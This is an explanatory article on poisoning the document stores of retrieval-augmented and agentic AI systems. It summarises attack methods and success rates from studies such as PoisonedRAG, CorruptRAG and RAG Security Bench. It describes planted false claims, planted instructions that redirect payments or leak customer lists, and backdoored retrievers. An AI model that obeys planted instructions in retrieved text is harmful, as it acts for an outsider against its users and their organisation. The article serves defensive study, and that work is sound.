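# Retrieval-augmented AI agents and manipulated document stores

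## How agents retrieve documents and where a corpus can be manipulated

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a query from a collection, called its corpus, and gives them to a language model (a program that generates text) as context for its output. The term dates from 2020. RAG lets a model use material missing from its training data, such as a company's internal rules or this week's news. Single-shot RAG retrieves once and then answers. In agentic RAG, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop, and it may call other tools, for example to send an email or fill in a form.

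Both kinds of system rely on text that other people wrote. Corpus poisoning means planting or altering content in a corpus so that a system that retrieves it goes wrong. The attacker does not need to touch the model or the user's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on attacks against RAG systems, 42 of which dealt mainly with content that an attacker plants before retrieval.

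### From a document to the model's context

Suppose a company's AI assistant can search the staff wiki and file expense claims. An employee who paid 240 francs a night for a hotel in Zurich asks the assistant to claim the money back if the travel policy allows it.

The policy is too long to process whole, so the system has already split it into passages. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to its document search service, lists a default passage length of 800 tokens (words or parts of words), with 400 tokens shared between consecutive passages so that a sentence near a boundary also appears with the text around it. The system then computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a query arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too.

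The retriever, the component that ranks documents by their relevance to a query, compares the two lists. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding **q** and the passage's embedding **d**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

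Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three to keep the arithmetic simple. The query about hotel limits is (3, 4, 0), a passage on hotel limits is (4, 3, 0), a passage on parking costs is (0, 3, 4) and a passage on the bicycle shed is (0, 0, 5). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity to the query is 24/25 = 0.96 for the hotel passage, 12/25 = 0.48 for the parking passage and 0 for the bicycle shed passage. The retriever passes on the K highest-ranked documents, called the top-K. With K = 2, the model receives the hotel and parking passages, although the parking passage doesn't help answer the query.

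Texts can be similar in meaning without sharing words. In an example from OpenAI, the query is about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the query but has a cosine similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating moon cake shares more words and scores 28%. Neither word overlap nor cosine similarity measures truth, so a passage with a false hotel limit can match the employee's question as closely as the passage with the real one.

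The system then puts the selected passages into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it generates its output. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write this last step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where q is the query, D the corpus, R(q, D) the set of top-K documents, P the standing instructions from the developer and F the language model. Single-shot RAG ends with this step.

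Many products add further steps. Some rewrite the query first, some combine embedding scores with keyword matches, and some use a reranker, a second model that rescores the best candidates. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) tested existing poisoning attacks on pipelines with splitting and reranking and found that their success fell severely. Attacks designed for the whole pipeline did much better, so the extra steps don't protect a system by themselves. Still, results from a bare top-K system may not carry over to a product that has these steps.

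### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model generates either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list files. The software runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a final message. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

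The travel assistant goes round the loop four times:

| Step | What the model has in its history | What it issues | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request | Search: hotel limit per night | The limit is 180 francs, except in the cities listed in Schedule C |
| 2 | The request and the first passage | Search: Schedule C hotel limits | Zurich: 260 francs |
| 3 | All of the above | Call to the expenses tool: claim 240 francs a night | A confirmation number |
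| 4 | All of the above | Message to the employee | Nothing; the loop ends |

The employee's request doesn't contain the words "Schedule C", so the model could search for them only because the first search returned them. Unless the exception also ranked in the top K, single-shot RAG would have retrieved only the 180-franc limit and would probably have told the employee that the hotel was too expensive.

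*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agentic RAG, formalizes this dependence. At step t the agent holds a working memory M<sub>t</sub>, which begins with the user's question. The model chooses an action a<sub>t</sub> with a probability that depends on M<sub>t</sub>. If the action is a search, the result o<sub>t</sub> joins the memory, so that M<sub>t+1</sub> = M<sub>t</sub> ∪ {o<sub>t</sub>} and every later action is conditioned on that result. When the model chooses to stop, it generates the answer from everything in the final memory.

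Repeated searching can help or hinder someone who plants content. A false sentence in the first passage could send the assistant to the wrong schedule, changing both what it reads next and what it concludes. But each further search may also retrieve competing evidence, meaning correct documents in the corpus that contradict a planted claim. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

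During a long task, an agent's history can approach the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise its history. If such a summary includes a false figure, the figure can remain in the agent's context after the passage it came from is gone.

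Agents do not always search by embedding. Claude Code finds files by name or by matching text patterns, and opens them only when it needs them. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared embedding search with grep, a standard tool for finding exact strings, on 116 questions about long conversation histories. Answers were generally more accurate with grep, though accuracy also depended heavily on the software around the model. Experiments that test only an embedding retriever therefore cover just one of several ways a planted document can reach an agent.

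### Who can write to the stores

The travel assistant needs only a wiki and an expenses tool, but a company's agents may have access to much more. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists code repositories, issue tickets, an internal knowledge base, customer records, data warehouses, team chat, internal and external email, uploaded files and the public internet. Agents can read all of these stores, but who can write to them varies greatly.

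| Store | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|
| Public web | Anyone who can publish a page; on someone else's page, also advertisers, commenters and suppliers of embedded content |
| Public wikis and forums | Anyone, sometimes without an account |
| Company wiki or shared drive | Employees and contractors, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts |
| Inbox | Anyone who knows the address |
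| Support tickets | Customers, through a form, and staff |
| Code repository | Its maintainers; on a public project, strangers can also open issues and propose changes |
| Database | Staff and software, including forms that copy in text from outsiders |
| Knowledge graph | Often nobody directly: software extracts it from documents, so whoever can write the documents can affect it |
| Agent memory | The agent itself, on the basis of what it has read |

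Web pages often contain material that their owners didn't write. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes pages that combine the owner's text with scripts, advertisements and embedded services from other parties, whom neither the visitor nor the site's operator knows in advance. On forums and public wikis, outside contributors write most of the content. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions, three openly available agents retrieved between 17% and 23% of their pages from platforms such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube.

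A knowledge graph stores entities and the relations between them, such as Zurich belonging to Schedule C. Some systems build one from their documents and retrieve summaries of it instead of passages. Tran and colleagues report that poisoning that works on ordinary RAG is less effective against these systems, but that later researchers designed attacks on the graph itself. Agent memory is a store, often of plain notes, that the agent writes to during one task and retrieves from in later ones. Outsiders can't write to it directly, but their text can get in if the agent reads it and takes a note.

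An attacker who can write to a corpus rarely has full control of it. Tran and colleagues consider the realistic attacker to be one who can insert documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. In the travel example, this attacker could add false hotel limits to the wiki, but the true ones would remain there too.

A corpus can also contain false content without an attack. An outdated travel policy that nobody removed would mislead the assistant in much the same way as a forged one. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), which compares four RAG designs, includes plainly written false passages partly to represent the outdated and mistaken entries that companies already have.

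### Planted claims and planted instructions

A planted claim is poisoned content that works by stating something false. For example, a passage in the staff wiki might wrongly give Zurich's hotel limit as 500 francs. A planted instruction, or indirect prompt injection, works by telling the model to do something. A line on the same wiki page might tell any assistant that reads it to direct payments to a different account.

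The two attacks exploit different weaknesses. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls one "attribution confusion", in which the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions inside the data it reads. In the other, "judgment manipulation", the model correctly treats the text as data but is misled by it. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop the line about the payment account but not the 500-franc limit, because the assistant has to read hotel limits to do its job.

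*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) gives an example of each for agents that analyse databases. In one, a planted file contradicts the database's definition of revenue. The agent has no rule for choosing between the two definitions, and it follows the file and reports an inflated total. In the other, an outsider writes a note in a table cell asking for the customer contact list, and the agent includes the list in its output.

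Planted commands and planted claims can overlap. The planted revenue file is phrased as a command but works like a planted claim, because it misrepresents how the company counts its revenue. Legitimate documents also contain many commands. For example, a travel policy includes an instruction to attach a receipt, which a good assistant follows. A filter that removed every imperative sentence from retrieved text would make the policy useless.

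Studies often deal with only one type of manipulation. *RAGuard* (2026), a proposed defence, addresses "factual corpus poisoning", which covers fabricated facts, contradictions and corrupted reasoning. It expressly leaves out planted instructions, and it also leaves out retrieval jamming, in which an attacker floods the corpus with irrelevant passages to crowd out the useful ones. Good results for such a defence are evidence only about planted claims.

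### Poisoned training data and compromised retrievers

Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned corpus does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Deleting a forged page from the wiki therefore ends its direct influence on new searches, although copies may survive in the agent's memory or in earlier reports. The effect of poisoned training data is harder to remove and can persist whatever documents the model later receives. Some attacks combine the two methods. Tran and colleagues describe models deliberately trained to misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger, which can arrive in a retrieved document.

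The retriever is a trained model, and many organisations download one instead of training their own. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) showed that a maliciously trained retriever can mislead a search agent even when every document in the corpus is genuine and the agent is sound. Checking the documents would not reveal the attack. The remedy is to know where the retriever came from and to test it, so this is a separate threat from corpus poisoning, even if the user sees the same wrong answer.

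### Four conditions for harm

A planted document does harm only if it clears four hurdles in turn.

Korn describes three ways an attacker can get a document into the store: editing a wiki page, uploading a file to a shared repository, or compromising a source that supplies the corpus. In most experiments, the researchers skip this step and place the document in the corpus themselves. Zhang and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic for private or curated stores, and they chose to study public platforms partly because anyone can post there.

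A planted document can affect an agent's answer only if the system retrieves it. In single-shot RAG, the attacker can often guess the query, since it is the user's question or close to it. An agent writes its own queries. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes this as a barrier for a single planted page, but cites work in which well-designed documents were still retrieved reliably after the agent rewrote the query. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) notes that search results can list a planted page without displaying its false claim, so the study records exactly what text reached the model in each run.

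**The model repeats the planted claim or follows the planted instruction.** It might instead rely on the competing evidence, mention both versions, or reject the page as out of place.

**It reaches an answer or action that matters.** The employee's hotel cost 240 francs. If the assistant accepts a false limit of 500 francs instead of the true 260, it files the same claim as before and no harm follows. If the hotel had cost 400 francs, the same false limit would lead the assistant to claim more than the policy allows. Xu and colleagues observe in their survey that any attack on a RAG system can grow from a wrong answer into an unsafe action, and the agent's tools make this possible.

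The chance of harm is the product of four probabilities, each of them conditional on the document having cleared the hurdles before it:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{enters})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{enters})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{matters}\mid\text{followed})$$

For an agent, the second factor covers all the searches in a task, so a later search may still retrieve a document that the first one missed. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) similarly calculates success rates for attacks on agent memory from how often the content is written to memory, how often it is retrieved once written, and how often it is used once retrieved.

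*The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraud against coding agents, reports a trial in which researchers put up help pages for 56 tasks on public domains and let an agent search the live web freely. The agent retrieved the intended page in 46 tasks and adopted its guidance in 43. In the ten tasks where retrieval failed, similarly titled pages ranked higher. In the three where the agent read the page but did not adopt its guidance, it was wary of outside advice on a company's internal operations. For legal and safety reasons the pages contained only genuine help, so the trial measured whether the agent would find and trust them, not whether it would go on to accept something harmful.

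### Attack success rate

Studies usually summarize results with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the system gives the output or takes the action the attacker wanted. Korn counts a trial as a success when the response contains the attacker's wrong answer but not the correct one. An assistant that mentions the false hotel limit to refute it has therefore not failed.

Conditioned ASR is the same rate calculated over only selected trials, such as those in which the retriever returned the poisoned document. A hypothetical experiment shows how much the choice of trials matters. Researchers put the false 500-franc limit into the wiki and run 200 trials, each with a hotel that costs more than the true limit but less than the false one. The planted passage reaches the model in 120 trials, and the assistant accepts the false limit in 60 of those. It files a forbidden claim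 in 48 of the 60, and the expenses tool rejects the amount in the other 12.

The researchers also run the same 200 requests with a clean wiki, and the assistant handles 160 of them correctly. On those 160 requests, the assistant with the poisoned wiki retrieves the planted passage 100 times and makes 32 forbidden claims.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, all trials | 48 / 200 | 24% |
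| Conditioned on retrieval | 48 / 120 | 40% |
| Conditioned on a correct result with a clean wiki | 32 / 160 | 20% |
| Conditioned on both | 32 / 100 | 32% |

All four rates describe the same experiment. The 24% figure best estimates how often this assistant would go wrong once the passage is in the wiki. The 40% figure isolates what happens after retrieval, so it is the one to use when comparing how well different models resist a document they have retrieved. Counting only requests that the assistant handled correctly without the passage excludes those it would have got wrong anyway. Because the researchers planted the passage themselves, none of the rates accounts for the difficulty of getting it into the wiki, and so none measures the chance that an outsider could harm the company.

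Researchers also define success differently. If the experiment had counted acceptance of the false limit as success, instead of a filed claim, its ASR would have been 60 out of 200, or 30%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that such differences make published results hard to compare, and reports separately whether an agent reached the attacker's page, tried to interact with it and was compromised. *Hidden in Memory* gives some of its rates for a whole family of attacks. These rates estimate the best result among several variants, so they are higher than the rate for any one variant.

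## Benchmarks on single-shot question answering

Early research on corpus poisoning mostly tested systems that retrieve once and then answer a factual question. They are convenient to study because each question has a known answer. Researchers pick a false answer, plant texts that support it and count how often the system repeats it. These success rates are the baseline for judging whether agents are more or less vulnerable. Many are above 80%, but they depend heavily on how many correct documents compete with the planted ones.

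### From five planted texts to one

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) introduced what it called the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for instance that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI, and adds five texts to the corpus that support the false answer. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model. The attacker has the retriever's parameters in one variant and knows nothing about the retriever in the other. *PoisonedRAG* tested both variants on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. Even without access to the retriever, the attack produced the false answer for 97% of the target questions.

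Each planted text had to rank among the retrieved documents and lead a model to the false answer when it was the only context. The attack also owed much of its success to the number of planted texts. The system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker had planted five, so if all five ranked high enough, the model received nothing else. In the travel example, the assistant would be asked for Zurich's hotel limit and given five forged pages that all list 500 francs. The only competing evidence would be what the model remembers from its training. The 97% figure therefore measures how a model behaves when an attacker has filled its context, and is weak evidence of how a model chooses between documents that disagree.

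In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 50 Natural Questions queries on a clean corpus and counted how many of the top five retrieved texts supported the right answer. Most queries had fewer than three such texts and only a few had four, so five planted texts would outnumber the correct ones. The researchers thought planting that many would be costly and easy to detect.

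CorruptRAG allows the attacker only one planted text per question. The other four retrieved documents are genuine and may contain the right answer, so the planted text has to discredit that answer as well as assert a false one. One variant presents the correct answer as outdated, because language models tend to trust recent information. In a second variant, a language model rewrites this material to read like ordinary reference text. Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer in advance.

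Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, kept the one-document limit but used harder questions, whose answers depend on several linked facts. Their attack, AuthChain, succeeded more often than earlier attacks across six language models.

### What happens when the corpus contains more correct documents

Earlier teams had each used their own questions and models, so their success rates were hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) put 13 attacks through the same set of tests, called RAG Security Bench. Seven aim for a specific false answer, three try to make the system refuse a chosen question, and three try to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. For each category, the researchers selected 100 target questions per dataset, leaving out any for which the clean system already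 gave the attacker's answer. The default system passed the five top-ranked texts it retrieved to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The benchmark has five question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several texts), MS MARCO (Bing searches), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). Each also has a medium version, which adds five correct texts to the corpus for every target question, and a large version, which adds 30. The table shows the ASR of five attacks on Natural Questions, with the average number of planted texts among the five retrieved in brackets.

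| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 0.62 (4.8) | 0.11 (2.4) | 0.03 (1.0) |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 0.94 (4.6) | 0.16 (1.0) | 0.08 (0.4) |
| CorruptRAG, first variant | 0.89 (4.3) | 0.14 (0.4) | 0.00 (0.0) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten variant | 0.88 (4.8) | 0.50 (2.0) | 0.20 (0.9) |
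| Planted instruction to refuse | 0.85 (3.8) | 0.03 (0.3) | 0.02 (0.1) |

The numbers in brackets follow from the benchmark's F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of retrieved texts that are planted, with recall, the share of planted texts that the system retrieves. If the attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, of which *n* are planted, both shares equal *n*/5 and so does their combination:

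$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{n}{5}$$

The benchmark must have planted several texts per question for CorruptRAG too, because the attack's F1 scores exceed 0.33, the maximum possible when only one of five retrieved texts is planted. These results therefore don't test CorruptRAG under its original limit of one planted text per question.

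Correct documents protect the system in two ways. They can push planted texts out of the top five, which is mainly what stopped the first CorruptRAG variant. With five correct texts added per question, the system retrieved an average of only 0.4 of that variant's planted texts. Correct documents can also outweigh planted texts that reach the model. PoisonedRAG still took up about half the places in the medium version, but its ASR fell from 0.62 to 0.11. The rewritten CorruptRAG texts took up slightly fewer places but succeeded in half the trials, so the content of a planted text matters as well as the number of places it takes. On the large version of MS MARCO, the same attack still had an ASR of 0.44.

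The expanded versions probably overstate how much protection a real corpus would offer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts for the attacked questions, and the researchers put the exact question at the start of each text to make it rank higher. Ordinary documents rarely begin with the user's question, and a company doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose. Well-known facts may appear on hundreds of pages, but a company's wiki might give its price limit for Zurich hotels only once. That case is closer to the original Natural Questions corpus, where most target questions retrieved a single correct text.

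PoisonedRAG's 0.62 is also far below the 97% in the original paper, even though Zhang and colleagues used the original code. They traced much of the gap to the model that wrote the planted texts. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the writer, the ASR against the same system rose to 0.84. They kept GPT-4o-mini for the main tests because they estimated that this attack on Natural Questions cost $10 with it and $96 with GPT-4.1. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that newer models had learned to resist the attack. They compared the two writers only on the original Natural Questions corpus, so the ASR might drop less on the expanded versions if the planted texts were better written.

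### The effects of model, retriever and K

All ten language models in the benchmark were substantially vulnerable on the original Natural Questions corpus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was markedly more resistant than the others, especially when the attack aimed for a specific false answer. A larger model was not always safer. With texts written by GPT-4.1-mini, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 73% of trials against both GPT-4o-mini and the more capable GPT-4.1.

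In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) varied several parts of a RAG system at once, testing 432 configurations on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They then used regression to estimate the average effect of varying each part. The choice of model had the largest effect on attack success rate (ASR). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an ASR about 17 percentage points higher than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, partly because Llama more often declined to answer. Passage length and overlap made little difference within the ranges tested.

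Changing the retriever hardly affected PoisonedRAG on the original Natural Questions corpus, where its ASR was between 0.63 and 0.67 with all three retrievers that Zhang and colleagues tried. The retriever mattered more when the corpus contained more correct texts, since these help only if the retriever ranks them above the planted ones. On the medium version, the first CorruptRAG variant had an ASR of 0.15 with the default retriever, Contriever, and 0.13 with ANCE, but 0.66 with a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO.

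The similarity measure can matter even more. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two embeddings by their lengths. If a system uses the dot product alone, a text with a long embedding can score highly without being closer in meaning. Phantom, an attack that aims to make the system refuse questions containing a trigger phrase, had an ASR of 0.97 on Natural Questions with the dot product but never succeeded with cosine similarity.

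Pereira and colleagues compared embedding search with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words, and with a retriever that follows links in a graph of documents. Compared with BM25, embedding search lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 7 percentage points and graph retrieval lowered it by about 14. These differences may not hold for other attacks, because the researchers wrote the planted passages to repeat words from the question, which helps them rank higher under word matching. Graph retrieval also led the models to decline more questions, so part of its lower ASR came from unanswered questions rather than correct answers.

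Retrieving more documents makes both correct and planted ones more likely to appear. In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, raising the number retrieved (K) from 2 to 5 increased the chance that at least one planted passage reached the model by about 9 percentage points. Whether this led to more false answers depended on the dataset and the retriever. In RAG Security Bench, most attacks on the original Natural Questions corpus worked well at every K, because the additional texts were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded versions, a larger K retrieved more planted texts, but most attacks became no more successful because correct texts were retrieved too. On the medium version, however, a larger K made the two CorruptRAG variants more successful.

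### A second database and a reranker

Redundancy can also come from a separate source. In some configurations, Pereira and colleagues gave the system two databases with copies of the same documents and planted false passages in only one. Adding the clean copy lowered ASR by about 4 percentage points compared with a single poisoned database. Poisoning the second copy too raised ASR by about 6 points, to slightly above its level with one poisoned database. The clean copy gave much weaker protection than RAG Security Bench's expanded corpora, although the experiments also differ in their attacks, models and questions. A duplicate database repeats existing evidence, whereas the expanded corpora contain new texts written to answer the exact questions under attack.

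A reranker can remove planted texts after the first search has found them. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two rerankers on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. They again planted five texts per question. For each of 500 questions per dataset, the system found 100 candidate texts, and the reranker kept the five it ranked highest.

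When Meta's Llama 3 8B answered Natural Questions, one of these rerankers cut the ASR of CorruptRAG's first variant from 85.8% to 3.0%. The ASR of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. These rerankers process the question and the document together, unlike an embedding retriever, and Yang and colleagues argue that this exposes passages in which the attacker has inserted the question unnaturally. Yang and colleagues also added the question to every candidate before reranking, which removed the advantage of planted texts that already contained it. A product that omits this step might not get the same benefit.

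The researchers then designed an attack with the reranker in mind. It succeeded in 72.2% of trials when the attacker had the reranker's parameters, and a simpler variant that didn't need them succeeded in 63.0%. With only one planted document, the stronger variant reached 58.6% on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* found the same pattern. Yang and colleagues used only small open models. Llama 3 8B was a weak reader, answering just 37.4% of the Natural Questions queries correctly with the reranker and no attack.

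### When the model already knows the answer

A model may give a false answer because planted text overrode a correct answer it would otherwise have given, or because it couldn't answer correctly even without that text. To separate these cases, Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, first asked two models 100 questions without any documents. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages per question, with zero to three of them false, and a prompt to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without documents.

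| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers even though none of the passages was deliberately false. Yigit-Sert had selected these passages automatically from Wikipedia, and suggests that some were incomplete or irrelevant. With three false passages, GPT-4o lost 42 answers, so deliberate falsehood accounts for 14 of these errors and ordinary retrieval for the other 28. It still answered the remaining 32 questions correctly, although every passage contradicted the right answer. With one false passage among the three, it lost only three more answers than with none, a difference too small to be strong evidence with 74 questions.

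Models trained to reason at length before answering can still be misled by a single planted document. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, against a planted document that presents a false chain of reasoning. The tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets and retrieved five documents per question. For DeepSeek-R1 on Natural Questions, the planted document was among the five in 99% of trials and misled the model in 66.7% of those, for an overall attack success rate (ASR) of 66%. Across all three models and datasets, the overall ASR ranged from 52% to 80%.

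These rates assume an unusually well-placed attacker, who can see the system's reasoning, its answer and the documents it retrieved, and can revise the planted document up to three times for each question. First drafts succeeded in only 21% to 47% of trials. Documents adjusted for one model usually worked less well on the others. The experiment shows that one document can mislead a reasoning model, but the higher rates apply to an attacker who has tested earlier drafts on the target.

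Song and colleagues also compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reasoning model of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A planted instruction to ignore the other documents succeeded in 65% of trials against the ordinary model and 32% against the reasoning model. For a single PoisonedRAG text, which makes a false claim without giving any instruction, the rates were 58% and 51%. In this comparison, reasoning training protected much better against planted instructions than against planted claims.

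### From question answering to agents

All these experiments score answers, but none measures how hard it would be to get the texts into the corpus or what a person or program does with the answer. They therefore cover only the middle two of the four conditions for harm. The answer format can also affect the result. The RAG Security Bench prompt requires the model to answer from the retrieved texts as briefly as possible and without explanation, so a model that noticed a conflict would have little opportunity to report it. An assistant that can write a paragraph, or ask the employee which hotel limit is current, might do better with the same documents.

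The attack success rate (ASR) can include failures that the attack did not cause. In one of RAG Security Bench's additional tests, the target question comes at the end of a five-turn conversation. The system retrieved none of the texts planted by Phantom, yet Phantom's recorded ASR was 0.20 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.73 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Phantom is counted as successful whenever the model says it doesn't know, and these models evidently said so without having retrieved any planted text. The ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate for the same questions on a clean corpus.

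The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. PaLM 2, which Zou and colleagues used for their original tests, was no longer available when Zhang and colleagues tried to repeat them in 2025. Even the studies published in 2026 used models released in 2025 or earlier. The rates for current models may be higher or lower than those reported.

For agents, the most important assumption is that the attacker knows the question. Most of the attacks that aim for a specific answer need a planted text that closely matches the user's query. The five-turn conversations weaken that match because the system uses the earlier turns to rewrite the last question before it searches. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 0.62 to 0.44. The ASR of the planted instruction to give a false answer fell from 0.94 to 0.17, although about half of the texts containing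 that instruction still reached the model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the planted texts on systems that search repeatedly or decide whether to search at all. One of them, IRCoT, searches again if its draft doesn't yet contain an answer. PoisonedRAG succeeded against it in 60% of trials, almost the same as against single-shot RAG, perhaps because a planted text supplies an answer immediately, which ends the search. Another, FLARE, first drafts an answer from the model's own knowledge and searches only if the model assigns that draft a low probability. PoisonedRAG succeeded against FLARE in 11% of trials. But not always searching also kept FLARE from using good documents. On the corpus with 30 correct texts added per question, it answered 77% of the questions correctly under the same attack, compared with 89% for the system that always searched.

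## The same planted document against single-pass and agentic retrieval

The tests of IRCoT and FLARE showed that a system's search method can change how often planted text misleads it, but they used several planted texts per question. Korn planted one document per question and compared four RAG designs with the same language model and corpus. A document that discredited competing sources misled single-shot RAG on 82% of the questions it could otherwise answer, but agentic RAG on only 44%. The experiment can't show which part of the agent's design made it harder to mislead.

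### Four designs with the same model

The questions came from Natural Questions, and the corpus was its 2.68 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each. Korn kept only questions for which a passage with the correct answer ranked in the top ten before any document was planted, so an ordinary search could find evidence that competed with the planted document. About a third of the test set qualified. Korn then used a language model to remove 229 questions whose intended false answer could also count as correct, which left 921.

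All four designs used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The single-shot system retrieved ten passages and answered from them in one call. The agentic system had two tools, one that returned ten passages for any query and one that opened a document by its identifier. The model decided how often to use them and when to stop.

The debate system was a version of MADAM-RAG, a design from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). Each of the ten retrieved passages goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that passage alone. The copies then read one another's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Another copy, the aggregator, then writes the answer the user sees.

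The recursive system followed *Recursive Language Models* (2025). This design stores the documents as a variable in a programming environment instead of placing them all in the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the text and can start further model calls on selected parts. Korn gave this system far more text than the others. It received every passage from each Wikipedia article that appeared in the top 100 search results, typically about 2,600 passages.

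Each design answered all the questions with a clean corpus and with two kinds of planted document. The plain passage stated a false answer in 80 to 120 words of encyclopedic prose. The adversarial passage, based on the rewritten variant of CorruptRAG, gave the same false answer and discredited competing sources. Its wording closely matched the question, which helped it rank highly. The attacker knew the question and the correct answer but not which design would read the document.

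| Design | Correct with clean corpus | ASR, plain passage | ASR, adversarial passage | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 s |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 s |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 336.9 s |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 s |

Both ASR columns cover only questions that the design answered correctly with the clean corpus. The plain-passage column also leaves out questions for which the system did not retrieve the planted passage. The adversarial column doesn't need this restriction, because the systems retrieved the adversarial passage almost every time.

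Three of the designs were almost equally accurate without an attack, so general ability doesn't explain the differences between them. The gap between the single-shot and agentic systems is far too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the adversarial passage are 79.3% to 84.5% for single-shot and 40.5% to 47.2% for agentic.

The plain passage misled the agent less than a third as often as it misled the single-shot system. Korn recommends agentic RAG where the main danger is outdated or mistaken pages, since it adds only a few seconds per question. Against a deliberate attacker, an agent that fails on more than two questions in five would still need other protection.

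### Wrong answers and undecided answers

Korn's rule for a successful attack excludes responses that settle on the correct answer, but it evidently includes many that list both answers without choosing one. Across the 921 questions, the debate system had an attack success rate of 51.9% with the adversarial passage, yet only 1.5% of its responses were simply wrong. The next table separates the wrong responses from those that don't choose.

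| Design, with the adversarial passage | Correct | Undecided between answers | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 16.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 72.6% |
| Agentic | 51.5% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 29.3% |
| Debate | 26.8% | 52.2% | 19.4% | 1.5% |
| Recursive | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 29.2% |

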